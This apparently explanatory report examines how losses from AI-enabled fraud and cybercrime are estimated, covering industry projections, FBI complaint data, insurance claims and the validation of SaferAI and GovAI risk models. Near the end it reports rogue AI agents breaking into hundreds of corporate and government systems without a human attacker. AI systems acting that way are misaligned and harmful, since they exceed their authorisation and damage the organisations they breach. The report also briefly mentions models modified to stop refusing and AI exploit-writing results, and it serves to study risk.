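If the tests, scoring and set-up stay fixed, a higher score is good evidence that newer AI models can do more of what the tests measure. The score isn't a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability.

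A Reuters survey in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Booz Allen's own incident responders handled 27% more cases in October 2026 than a year earlier. Kroll, another response firm, had an increase of 72%, and Sygnia said attacks had tripled. Readers could not have used changes in the index to predict which of these increases to expect. The incident counts don't measure AI's contribution to harm, since they include attacks without AI and depend on who each firm's clients are.

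Even as a measure of ability, a series becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. In Concordia AI's data, the best score on a test of exploiting flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, which leaves room for only 8.3 more points, however much AI improves. Scores on Booz Allen's planted flaw are already near the maximum, so they no longer separate strong models from weaker ones.

Replacing an old test with a harder one gives scores room to rise, but the new scores are no longer directly comparable with the old ones. Index builders can link them by running both versions on the same AI. If that AI scores 60 on the old version and 45 on the new one, a later AI that scores 54 on the new version has scored 20% higher, which is equivalent to 72 on the old scale. Without this link, the score would seem to fall from 60 to 54. The method works only if the ratio between scores on the two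 versions is about the same for every AI, which becomes less likely when the new tests require different skills.

Changes in set-up can be harder to notice. Concordia AI's best result on Cybench was 40, although Anthropic had reported 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Concordia AI also tested. The two may have used different tasks, tools or numbers of attempts. If a tester improves its harness between editions, an unchanged model can score higher. Keeping the harness fixed avoids this, but the scores then come to understate what attackers can do with newer software. Index builders could publish one score with a fixed set-up, for comparison over time, and another with the best harness available. They could also rerun a few older models whenever the best harness changes.

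## Industry projections of AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime losses

Dollar figures from consultancies, insurers and research firms are usually no easier to compare with a modelled loss than an index score is, because they cover all fraud or all cybercrime and the publisher hasn't estimated what losses would have been without AI.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The prediction, which Quartz reported, apparently first appeared in Deloitte's 2024 Financial Services Industry Predictions. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year, but four years of growth at that rate would bring losses to $37.3 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take 34.3% a year, so Deloitte may have rounded the total up.

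Deloitte started from the 26 types of crime that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks. It gave each type a "generative AI fraud risk" score and assumed growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for criminals' adoption of AI. It based these assumptions on past trends and input from its own fraud specialists, but its methodology note doesn't list the scores or growth rates. Deloitte writes "as much as" $40 billion, so the figure is closer to an upper estimate than a central one.

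AI therefore affects the projection only through the growth rates. The starting value is almost the same as the $12.5 billion in internet crime losses that people reported to the FBI in 2023, so it apparently includes nearly all of them, whether or not the criminals used AI. The FBI's 26 types of internet crime include harassment and threats of violence.

The totals in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) allow a check on the projection so far:

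| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before | Deloitte's path at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $21.4 billion |

Deloitte's projection has been close to recorded losses for two years, although losses would now have to grow 38% a year to reach the $40 billion it projected for 2027. Reported losses grew faster in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, than Deloitte projected for the years of generative AI. The match shows that Deloitte chose a reasonable growth rate for internet crime, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the growth.

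To get a marginal risk from the projection, someone would have to decide how fast fraud would have grown without AI. The answer changes the result enormously:

| Assumed yearly growth without AI | Losses in 2027 without AI | AI's share of the $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.3 billion | $27.7 billion |
| 10% | $18.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 20% | $25.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| 30% | $35.1 billion | $4.9 billion |

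Losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, have grown much more slowly than Deloitte projected in its aggressive scenario. In that scenario, generative AI email fraud could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027, compared with $2.7 billion for all such fraud in 2022. By 2025 the total, with or without AI, was only $3.0 billion, so it would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach that estimate. AI seems obviously useful for this type of crime, and in SaferAI's models a similar invoice scam had the largest uplift of all nine scenarios.

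Others repeated the projection without its qualifications. Quartz described the $40 billion as US banking losses, though the FBI's totals come from complaints by individuals and businesses of every sort. *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*, a white paper from the deepfake-detection company DuckDuckGoose, describes the $12.3 billion as "deepfake-enabled financial crime", which wrongly attributes nearly all internet crime losses reported in 2023 to AI.

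### Cybersecurity Ventures' trillions

The best-known figure for the global cost of cybercrime, $10.5 trillion for 2025, comes from Cybersecurity Ventures. The firm made this forecast in 2020 by assuming that a cost of $6 trillion in 2021 would grow by 15% a year. The $6 trillion was itself a forecast that the firm had made several years earlier.

In 2025, Braue reported a more recent projection of $12.2 trillion a year by 2031. Compared with $10.5 trillion in 2025, that implies growth of about 2.5% a year, down from the 15% assumed earlier, even though AI was getting much better at hacking over the same period. These totals don't separate crime that uses AI from crime that doesn't, so neither growth rate can be taken as an estimate of AI's effect.

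Cybersecurity Ventures' estimate of $10.5 trillion is also hard to reconcile with recorded losses. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion for 2025. Scaling that figure to the world by GDP, as Lukosiute and colleagues did for the previous year, gives about $79 billion. For underreporting to explain the difference, victims would have to report less than 1% of their losses, far below the FBI's estimate that about a tenth of victims report. The indirect costs that Cybersecurity Ventures includes explain only part of the gap.

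Many publishers of large loss estimates sell related products or services. Deloitte advises banks on fraud, and a forecast of rapidly growing losses helps sell detection software. Such estimates can still be accurate, and Deloitte's has held up fairly well so far. But the commercial interest makes it more important for publishers to show their inputs, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether an assumption is cautious or was chosen to suit the publisher.

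### What an attack costs the attacker

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, put a price on the other side of the crime. In July 2026, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, estimated what criminals would pay to have an AI carry out a whole cyberattack. They assumed that an attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers charge for AI, and multiplied this by current prices:

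| AI model | Price of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 |
| Other frontier models, such as GPT-5.5 | About a fifth of that |
| Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50–$100 |

This range is the price of 100 million tokens, not a loss or the price of a successful attack. The token count matches the budget that the UK AI Security Institute allowed for each attempt in a simulated attack on a company network, which Aldasoro and colleagues also describe. Mythos and GPT-5.5 took over the network in some attempts and failed in others. If an AI succeeds once in five attempts, each success costs five times the token price on average, and if a cheap model never succeeds, the $50 buys nothing. The estimate also leaves out the attacker's own time and other expenses. The ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026) gave the range as "the cost of launching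 an attack" and omitted the assumption about tokens.

The price is still useful as an input to a risk model. A gang in SaferAI's ransomware baseline makes 200 attempts a year and collects about $2.1 million in ransoms. AI would cost the gang $2 million a year at $10,000 per attempt, nearly everything it earns, but only $10,000 a year at $50 per attempt. The actual cost would be lower because most failed attempts would use fewer tokens, but a gang's choice between these AI models could determine whether attacking small firms is profitable.

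Aldasoro and colleagues expect the economics to favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system while an attacker needs only one way in. They found some signs of change in public data. Researchers and companies published almost 20 critical software flaws a day after 1 April 2026, up from 10 a day in 2022–25. But the count also rises as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws. A published flaw is also often one that a defender has found and repaired. The number of fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos, which presumably made the browser more secure.

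### Who bears the losses

In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, Surnow argues that small firms and firms outside the United States may suffer most from AI-powered attacks. Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model for the first two months and then about 200, mostly large multinationals. Even with access, small firms might not be able to afford the tokens or the staff. Criminals seeking large sums may therefore target wealthy companies abroad, while attacks within the United States may fall mainly on small ones.

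Surnow doesn't model losses from AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime or estimate their total. Her data are the costs of past incidents, such as the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021 and the $1.5 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. These incidents show that single attacks can be very expensive, but nearly all the victims were large, so the data can't show how losses will divide between large and small firms.

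The argument about attackers' costs gives her conclusion some support. In *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026), William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, said ransomware gangs used to choose their victims carefully because each attack needed a team. If AI makes the team unnecessary, small businesses that weren't worth the effort become targets. He called the evidence "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

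### Recorded losses that mention AI

The FBI published AI-related losses for the first time in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). For 2025, it counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of all complaints) and $893 million in AI-related losses (4.3% of all losses). No comparable figures exist for earlier years, so nobody can calculate a growth rate yet.

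Investment scams dominate:

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
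| Copyright and counterfeiting | $27 million | $10 million | 38% |

The figures are less precise than they look. The FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime, so the losses for the separate types should add up to $893 million, but they add up to $799 million. The gap is proportionally larger for complaint counts, which add up to about 13,500 instead of 22,364.

The larger problem is that the FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, which can miss a great deal of AI use. Someone defrauded by a well-written email has no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may have been involved. Victims probably notice a fake celebrity video more often than AI-written text, which may help explain why the share for email compromise is so low.

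The zero for AI-related ransomware losses is even less informative. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's ransomware loss figures normally exclude lost business, wages and the cost of outside help, and some victims report no loss at all. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, recovery costs make up four-fifths of the harm.

The same definition can also count crimes committed without AI. If a criminal sold shares in a nonexistent AI company by telephone, the victim's complaint would mention AI. The high share for copyright and counterfeiting may have a similar cause, since some people could be complaining that an AI copied their work.

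Even a perfect record of AI use would not give the marginal risk. Suppose criminals steal $4 million in scams that use AI, and would have stolen $3 million of that anyway with messages they wrote themselves. The AI-related loss is $4 million, but the marginal loss is $1 million. The marginal loss could also exceed the AI-related loss. If AI handles a gang's routine correspondence and frees its members to make more phone calls, the extra thefts may involve no AI that an investigator could find.

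Other sources give much higher shares. One in four cyber breaches in the first half of 2026 was AI-enabled, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re reported by Digital Insurance. Company breaches differ from the crimes people report to the FBI, where fraud accounts for about 85% of losses, and investigators may look for AI in ways that individual victims can't. If AI nonetheless played a part in a quarter of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI, the AI-related loss would be $5.2 billion, about six times the recorded $893 million. If a fifth of that $5.2 billion would not have been lost without AI, the loss caused by AI would be about $1 billion. The recorded figure could therefore greatly understate the losses involving AI and still, by coincidence, be close to the losses AI caused.

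### What insurers' claims add

Insurers split the cost of claims into two parts. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim, so:

claims cost per policy = frequency × severity

Insurance claims data fit the basic formula of a risk model well because they separate severity from frequency. Severity corresponds to the harm per successful attack, and frequency depends on the number of attackers, how many attempts they make and how often they succeed. Survey results and complaint totals can rarely be separated this cleanly. The FBI doesn't know how many victims never reported their losses, and survey respondents may guess what an attack cost them. An insurer knows how many policies it has sold and has a reason to check a loss before paying for it.

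Insurance claims can also show the effect of better defences, which projections of gross losses tend to leave out. In Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report*, which covers more than 100,000 policyholders, the average cost of a claim fell by 19% even as attacks increased. With that fall, claims would have to become 23% more frequent before the cost per policy rose. Coalition also sells security services to its customers, so they may be better protected than most firms. Deloitte describes banks' use of AI against fraud, but its note on method doesn't mention an allowance for better defences.

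Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses anonymised claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to examine where AI has caused sudden rises in claims and where it hasn't yet. It also covers the stages of an attack that criminals still carry out by hand. In November 2026, the company warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more frequent (Underhill, *Coalition*, 2026). Email compromise and fraudulent transfers made up 58% of claims in Coalition's earlier report. If they became 50% more frequent and nothing else changed, total claims would rise by 29%.

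Comparing types of claim is probably the best available way to estimate how many claims there would have been without AI. Suppose email fraud rises from 10 claims per 1,000 policies to 15, while a type of crime that AI hardly helps with rises from 10 to 12. This suggests that email fraud would have risen to about 12 without AI, so the actual rate is 25% higher than expected (15 ÷ 12 = 1.25). The method fails if something else affected only email fraud, such as a new payment system, but it makes the counterfactual explicit.

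Most claims figures that circulated in late 2026 include no such comparison. According to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*, clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. A Marsh executive said AI could account for "a significant number of these", based on signs that attackers were using it to find weaknesses. The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026) reported that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of claim notifications in October, and Sompo two and a half times its average.

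AI may well be behind much of these large increases, but October was an unusual month. On 21 October, Coalition warned its customers about two critical flaws in PHP, software that runs much of the web. Attackers can exploit such flaws with or without AI. Coalition wrote on 2 November that claims from the flaws had not yet arrived in large numbers and would lag the attacks by weeks, so they could inflate the figures for later months more than those for October. Tokio Marine expected its losses for the year to stay within plan, which suggests that claims had risen much more in number than in total cost.

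The insurer Allianz Commercial found that claims involving AI are often recorded under older headings such as cyber, crime or product liability (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data, although businesses in its annual survey ranked AI as their second-biggest worry. Hinton (2026) adds in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers aren't yet set up to track such claims. Allianz proposes four categories, only one of which, "AI-accelerated loss", covers criminals who use AI. The others include bad advice from a company's own AI and lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI products. A total for "AI losses" that combined all four could not be used to check a model of misuse.

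Insurance premiums are a poor measure of risk. Chubb notes that they lag the cost of claims, and S&P Global reported that prices were low while the number and cost of claims were rising. Competition between insurers can push prices down even when risk is growing.

Insurance claims also reflect only a small and unrepresentative part of the harm. The BIS has published an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents, and that small and medium-sized firms are the most underinsured. In Japan, only 8.8% of such firms said they had cyber insurance. If Surnow is right that small firms will bear the heaviest losses, most of those losses will not appear in insurers' data. Payouts also understate the most expensive attacks, because large US companies have average cover of $120 million and about ten losses a year have exceeded that amount.

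## How reviewers judged the models and whether they have been validated

Outside experts reviewed several of the models before publication, and SaferAI's cyber models drew detailed public criticism afterwards. Hardly anyone has compared the models' totals with actual events.

Barrett and colleagues chose their nine scenarios over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. One expert then reviewed each baseline, and one looked through all the simulated estimates. Halstead and Righetti thank more than 20 people for reviews, discussions and comments on their worm model, and credit an anonymous peer reviewer with making it "substantially better". Omer Nevo of the testing company Irregular co-authored Barrett and colleagues' report for SaferAI and also commented on Halstead and Righetti's report for GovAI.

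A reviewer who checks the numbers in someone else's formula can catch a bad number but has less reason to question the formula itself. The review of Righetti's model of biological attacks was more revealing because his eleven reviewers gave their own estimates of the probabilities and death tolls.

Forecasts have been compared with actual results more than the risk models have. Deloitte's fraud projection stayed close to the FBI's totals for two years, and the Forecasting Research Institute could check its participants' forecasts against a virology test and a laboratory trial.

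### Should experts estimate the total or its parts?

SaferAI summarised its cyber models in a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety, questioned the whole approach. He guessed that SaferAI would get more accurate results by describing a new AI system to experts in detail and asking them directly for the likely yearly damage. He would still want the experts to explain their reasoning, with calculations where helpful, so that others could check it.

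Jakub Krys, one of Barrett's co-authors, replied for SaferAI. He separated the issue of whether experts answer narrow questions better from the issue of whether modellers lose that advantage when they combine the answers. On the first issue, he reported that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. He also pointed to a textbook that cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of narrow questions, though he noted that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. He said the answer to the second issue wasn't clear.

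Easier questions don't necessarily get more accurate answers, and Roger thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about the formula, which SaferAI chose. Suppose two experts accept inputs that give a loss of $10 million, but one expects $50 million because she thinks a profitable attack will attract imitators. The model's estimate would still be $10 million and wouldn't reflect her disagreement.

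Krys answered that experts may disagree about a total because they have different attacks in mind. This happens even with narrow questions, and he expected broad ones to be worse. He conceded that averaging over different interpretations might be an advantage, and said he had no good counterargument and hadn't tested it.

His better argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that breaking the risk into steps and estimating each one helps firms choose defenses. A small firm that hears only that AI will add $150 million to ransomware losses can't tell whether to buy better backups or better login protection. The breakdown can still mislead if the formula leaves out something important, because the shares it assigns to the remaining factors will then be wrong too.

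Roger agreed that better data on narrow questions would be valuable for judging the total. He doubted that practice with such questions teaches modellers how to combine the answers, where he expected most of the difficulty. If it doesn't, SaferAI's method might do little better than one well-informed group, such as METR, making its best estimate without a formal procedure. He added that he wasn't confident and didn't know the field well.

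Halstead and Righetti cite evidence for and against making models more detailed. Breaking a question into parts improves accuracy in some cases, but simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are sparse. Each extra parameter also adds a choice by the researcher that readers will struggle to check.

Their own survey shows how much a direct estimate depends on the question. They asked respondents in two ways about the damage that worms would cause in 2026 without further progress in AI:

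| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an attack that costs at least $10 billion? (converted to expected damage from the first such attack) | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| How likely is each range of total damage? (added up, then confirmed or changed by the respondent) | About $15 billion | About $10 billion |

The totals in the second row include every worm attack in the year, but that explains only part of the gap, because the largest attacks should account for most of the damage. Past losses have averaged roughly $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti find the higher figures implausible and give them less weight.

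The likely cause is the estimates for the largest losses. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that damage would fall between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, so asking directly about rare, enormous losses also has a serious weakness.

The answers about capability and willingness imply a 38% yearly chance of a major worm attack for the median expert, while the direct answers imply about 12%. The survey can't show which approach is better, because the direct question was about a larger attack and the two sets of answers come from different waves.

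Krys said SaferAI would like to use both approaches and adjust the detailed model using the direct estimates, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A fair test would randomly assign similar experts to one approach or the other for the same scenario, then score their estimates against what happens. Ransomware attacks on small firms are frequent enough to make this possible.

### How attackers and defenders react

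Roger objected more specifically that multiplying fixed factors omits effects that could each change the total massively. More criminals will try an attack that pays well. Victims will spend more on security, and the easiest targets will run out. Governments or companies may take drastic action if losses are on course to become very high. Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, although this could backfire if users are slow to install the fixes.

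Krys accepted that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. He wasn't confident that experts would account for these reactions any better if SaferAI asked them only for a total.

The example below starts from the same four factors as the basic formula, with $1 million of harm per success:

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
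| Without AI | 100 | 2 | 5% | $10 million |
| AI doubles the success rate | 100 | 2 | 10% | $20 million |
| Higher profits attract 50 more attackers | 150 | 2 | 10% | $30 million |
| Victims improve their defences | 150 | 2 | 6% | $18 million |

If a modeller stops at the second row, the estimate will be too low while criminals are moving in and slightly too high once victims have adapted. So Roger is right that these reactions matter, but omitting them doesn't always bias the estimate in the same direction.

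Experts could allow for new gangs when they estimated the number of gangs for SaferAI's models. But the models hold defences constant, so experts who expected victims to respond had no obvious way to include that in their estimates.

Modellers could link the factors using copulas, mathematical functions that make high values of one quantity tend to occur with high values of another. Krys mentioned this option but said that experts would have to estimate more parameters, and bad estimates could do more harm than good. A copula also wouldn't describe a sequence in which attackers move first and defenders catch up a year later.

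GovAI's worm model counts only the first major attack in a year, which avoids part of the problem. This wouldn't work for ransomware, because SaferAI's baseline for smaller firms already includes 128 successful attacks a year.

Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' data, but it now increasingly only steals it. SaferAI's ransomware scenario requires encryption, so the model would not count the harm done by a gang that only steals data. Barrett and colleagues expect to have to update their models constantly and retire some of them.

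### False precision

Halstead and Righetti give wide ranges partly because, they warn, people tend to put too much weight on numerical estimates. They still prefer numbers to unaided intuition, which can be just as biased.

An estimate with a wide range can still be enough for a decision. The $2.4 billion estimate in the survey table has a 90% range of $470 million to $12 billion. If a government set a limit of $100 billion a year, the whole range would be below it, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If the limit were $1 billion, the range would include it, and the decision would depend on how cautious the government wanted to be.

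But the ranges cover only uncertainty about quantities that the modeller thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can conceive of all the relevant events in frontier AI, let alone assign probabilities to them. If AI makes a new kind of attack possible, widening the ranges for known kinds won't account for it. Publishing the assumptions helps more, because a reader who thinks of another attack can check whether the model includes it.

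The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of rare or unique events should not inform policy unless the systems involved are purely physical. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that such forecasts are useful for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker against a model of ransomware, a common crime, than against an estimate of the first AI-enabled epidemic.

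Published ranges and assumptions do little to prevent misunderstanding when others quote only the central number, as happened with Deloitte's $40 billion. A report's own summary can also mislead people who quote it. In their abstract, Halstead and Righetti report that total expected damage from worms rose "to tens of billions of dollars" with the imagined AI. That result is one of the figures GovAI trusts least, because it builds on baseline estimates that Halstead and Righetti call implausible 80 pages later.

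The same abstract puts the additional damage in "billions of dollars per year", which is a safer way to report a result because the wording shows that the estimate is rough. SaferAI's estimate of the most likely loss with the AI of October 2025, $103 million, looks exact when quoted without its range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to present such estimates in a way that is useful for decisions and faithful to the uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

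### Testing a model of frequent crime

To validate a ransomware model, researchers would need to make predictions before seeing the data, then compare them with the observed number of attacks, success rate at each step and losses. They would also need to know roughly which AI systems the attackers used, since SaferAI's estimates depend on the AI's benchmark scores.

SaferAI's most likely values imply 128 successful attacks a year on smaller firms without AI and about 265 with the AI of October 2025. If attacks are independent, a count that averages 128 typically varies by about 11 in either direction, so chance alone would hardly ever produce such a difference.

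Hidden attacks are a much bigger obstacle. Resilience's *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate*, about a common method for estimating companies' cyber losses, cites a UK survey in which only 40% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. If 40% of the 128 attacks became known, researchers would count 51. If the share then rose to 60%, they would count 77, so attacks would appear to have increased by half even though the actual number hadn't changed.

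Success rates are even harder to check, because most failed attempts leave no public record. Resilience argues that validation requires a single dataset containing both the security records used to estimate frequency and the insurance claims that followed. Insurers are among the few organisations that could assemble one, but only for the firms they insure.

A company can't validate a cyber risk model using only its own losses. Kovrr's *What a cyber risk number cannot tell you* gives the example of a firm with a predicted loss of $4 million. Neither a loss of zero nor a loss of $40 million would show that the prediction was wrong. Validation requires data from many organisations over many years, but the criminals, their AI and their victims' defences will all have changed in that time.

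SaferAI's wide ranges also make its model hard to test against observed losses. A rough calculation from the most likely values puts yearly losses at $104 million without AI and $246 million with the AI of October 2025. Both figures fall well within the simulated range for that AI, so an observed loss of either size would be compatible with the model and would provide almost no evidence about whether AI had more than doubled the harm or had no effect.

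Researchers could learn more by testing how AI's effects vary across attack steps and targets than by testing the predicted totals. The human experts' estimates imply that AI helps intruders gain higher privileges much more than it helps them spread through a network. Firms that investigate break-ins could check whether intruders now fail less often at gaining privileges but still get stuck when they try to spread. SaferAI's models also predict more new gangs attacking small firms than large ones. Neither comparison requires an accurate count of all attacks, though better defences could produce some of the same changes.

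### Testing a model of rare catastrophes

For events that may not happen for decades, the yearly record is a weak test. The table shows how likely ten years without the event would be if various estimates were correct:

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Chance of ten years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Major worm attack, Halstead and Righetti | 4% | 66% |
| Major worm attack, median expert's inputs | 38% | 0.8% |
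| Epidemic started by a lone attacker, Righetti, without further AI help | 0.15% | 98.5% |
| The same, with AI | 1.05% | 90% |

Ten years without an incident would be strong evidence against the 38% but would barely help to decide between Righetti's two estimates. Both worm figures assume no further progress in AI, but AI has since improved. If better AI makes worm attacks more likely, a decade without one would be even stronger evidence against the 38%, unless defences had also improved a great deal.

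Modellers can test some of the inputs to the total. The best example so far is the laboratory trial with novices, which showed that forecasters had overestimated mid-2025 AI. For computer worms, researchers can measure how quickly users install patches or how many hackers can develop an elite exploit with AI.

Halstead and Righetti compared their definition of an elite exploit with what Anthropic has published about Claude Mythos. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times with the same flaws. But no single exploit Anthropic described met the whole definition. For example, one of the most powerful worked against FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on only a small fraction of servers.

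The results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, and nobody outside Anthropic had verified them. They also don't show what share of moderately skilled hackers could do the same, which is the number in GovAI's condition.

Measuring that share perfectly would still not test the total, because no experiment can measure how many people would release a worm if they could. An accurate input makes the total more credible only to the extent that the other inputs and the formula are sound.

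SaferAI often cites the history of nuclear safety here. The first probabilistic study of US reactors, in 1975, drew intense criticism, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. The study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such faults. The accident supported the study's ranking of causes, though a single accident couldn't confirm its probabilities.

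Roger doubts that nuclear power is a good guide to decisions about advanced AI. He expects those decisions to resemble wartime ones, with adversaries and very complex systems. He suggests that AI risk reports should perhaps spend less effort on detailed nuclear-style analysis and more on discussing how much real-world feedback a developer will get to check its assumptions before it is too late. The misuse models differ greatly in how much feedback is available. People modelling ransomware can learn from new cases every month, but those modelling engineered epidemics might get no clear feedback until one happens.

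### Tests and uses by December 2026

SaferAI said in its post that it had not yet compared its models with real incidents but planned to. By December 2026, no such comparison seems to have appeared, and no outside group seems to have repeated the expert estimates.

There were many AI incidents in 2026, but few could be used to test a risk model. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that there had already been plenty of AI-assisted hacking but no major biological or chemical attack. By "major" he meant more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He mentioned a case in India in which attackers consulted AI models about making harmful substances such as ricin.

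The central estimates in all the biological models put the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic at about 1.5% a year or less, so a year without one is the expected result under every model. The hacking cases show that criminals use AI, which the cyber models already assume, but not how much it helps them.

The most publicised breaches of 2026 neither confirm nor refute the misuse models. According to the Harvard Gazette, rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. The misuse models all begin with a person who wants to attack. In these cases the AI acted without one, so the number of attackers in the formula would be zero, and so would the estimated harm. These breaches belong in a model of misaligned AI, like the one Anthropic began to sketch in its August risk report.

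Researchers who use incident totals will need to exclude these cases. Several hundred intrusions would outnumber the 128 successful attacks in SaferAI's small-firm baseline, so a database that counted them as crimes could make the predicted doubling appear to have happened. The breaches provide some evidence about one factor, the chance that a capable AI can get into a real organisation's systems. But an agent running on a developer's computers may have far more resources than a ten-person gang.

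A better test of the risk models may soon be possible. Casper said that AI models anyone can download stay about six months behind the best closed ones, and he thought one could match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have already uploaded about 15,000 that were modified to stop refusing requests. If Casper is right about the timing, SaferAI's assumption that attackers have full access to a capable AI will become more realistic. Researchers could also run the study GovAI imagined by giving such a model to moderately skilled hackers for three months and counting how many develop an elite exploit.

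Regulators and developers have shown interest in the methods, but none appears to have published a decision based on one of the models' totals. SaferAI said it had begun working with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations build their own risk models. Anthropic cited Righetti's model without adopting his estimates.

SaferAI researchers have described a more formal arrangement, based on practice in other industries. Regulators would require developers to build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with fixed limits before allowing a release. This would give auditors access to data that outside modellers lack, such as how people misuse an AI. The auditors would still have to decide how to combine that data with test scores, incident reports and experiments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*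 treats how to do this as another unanswered question.
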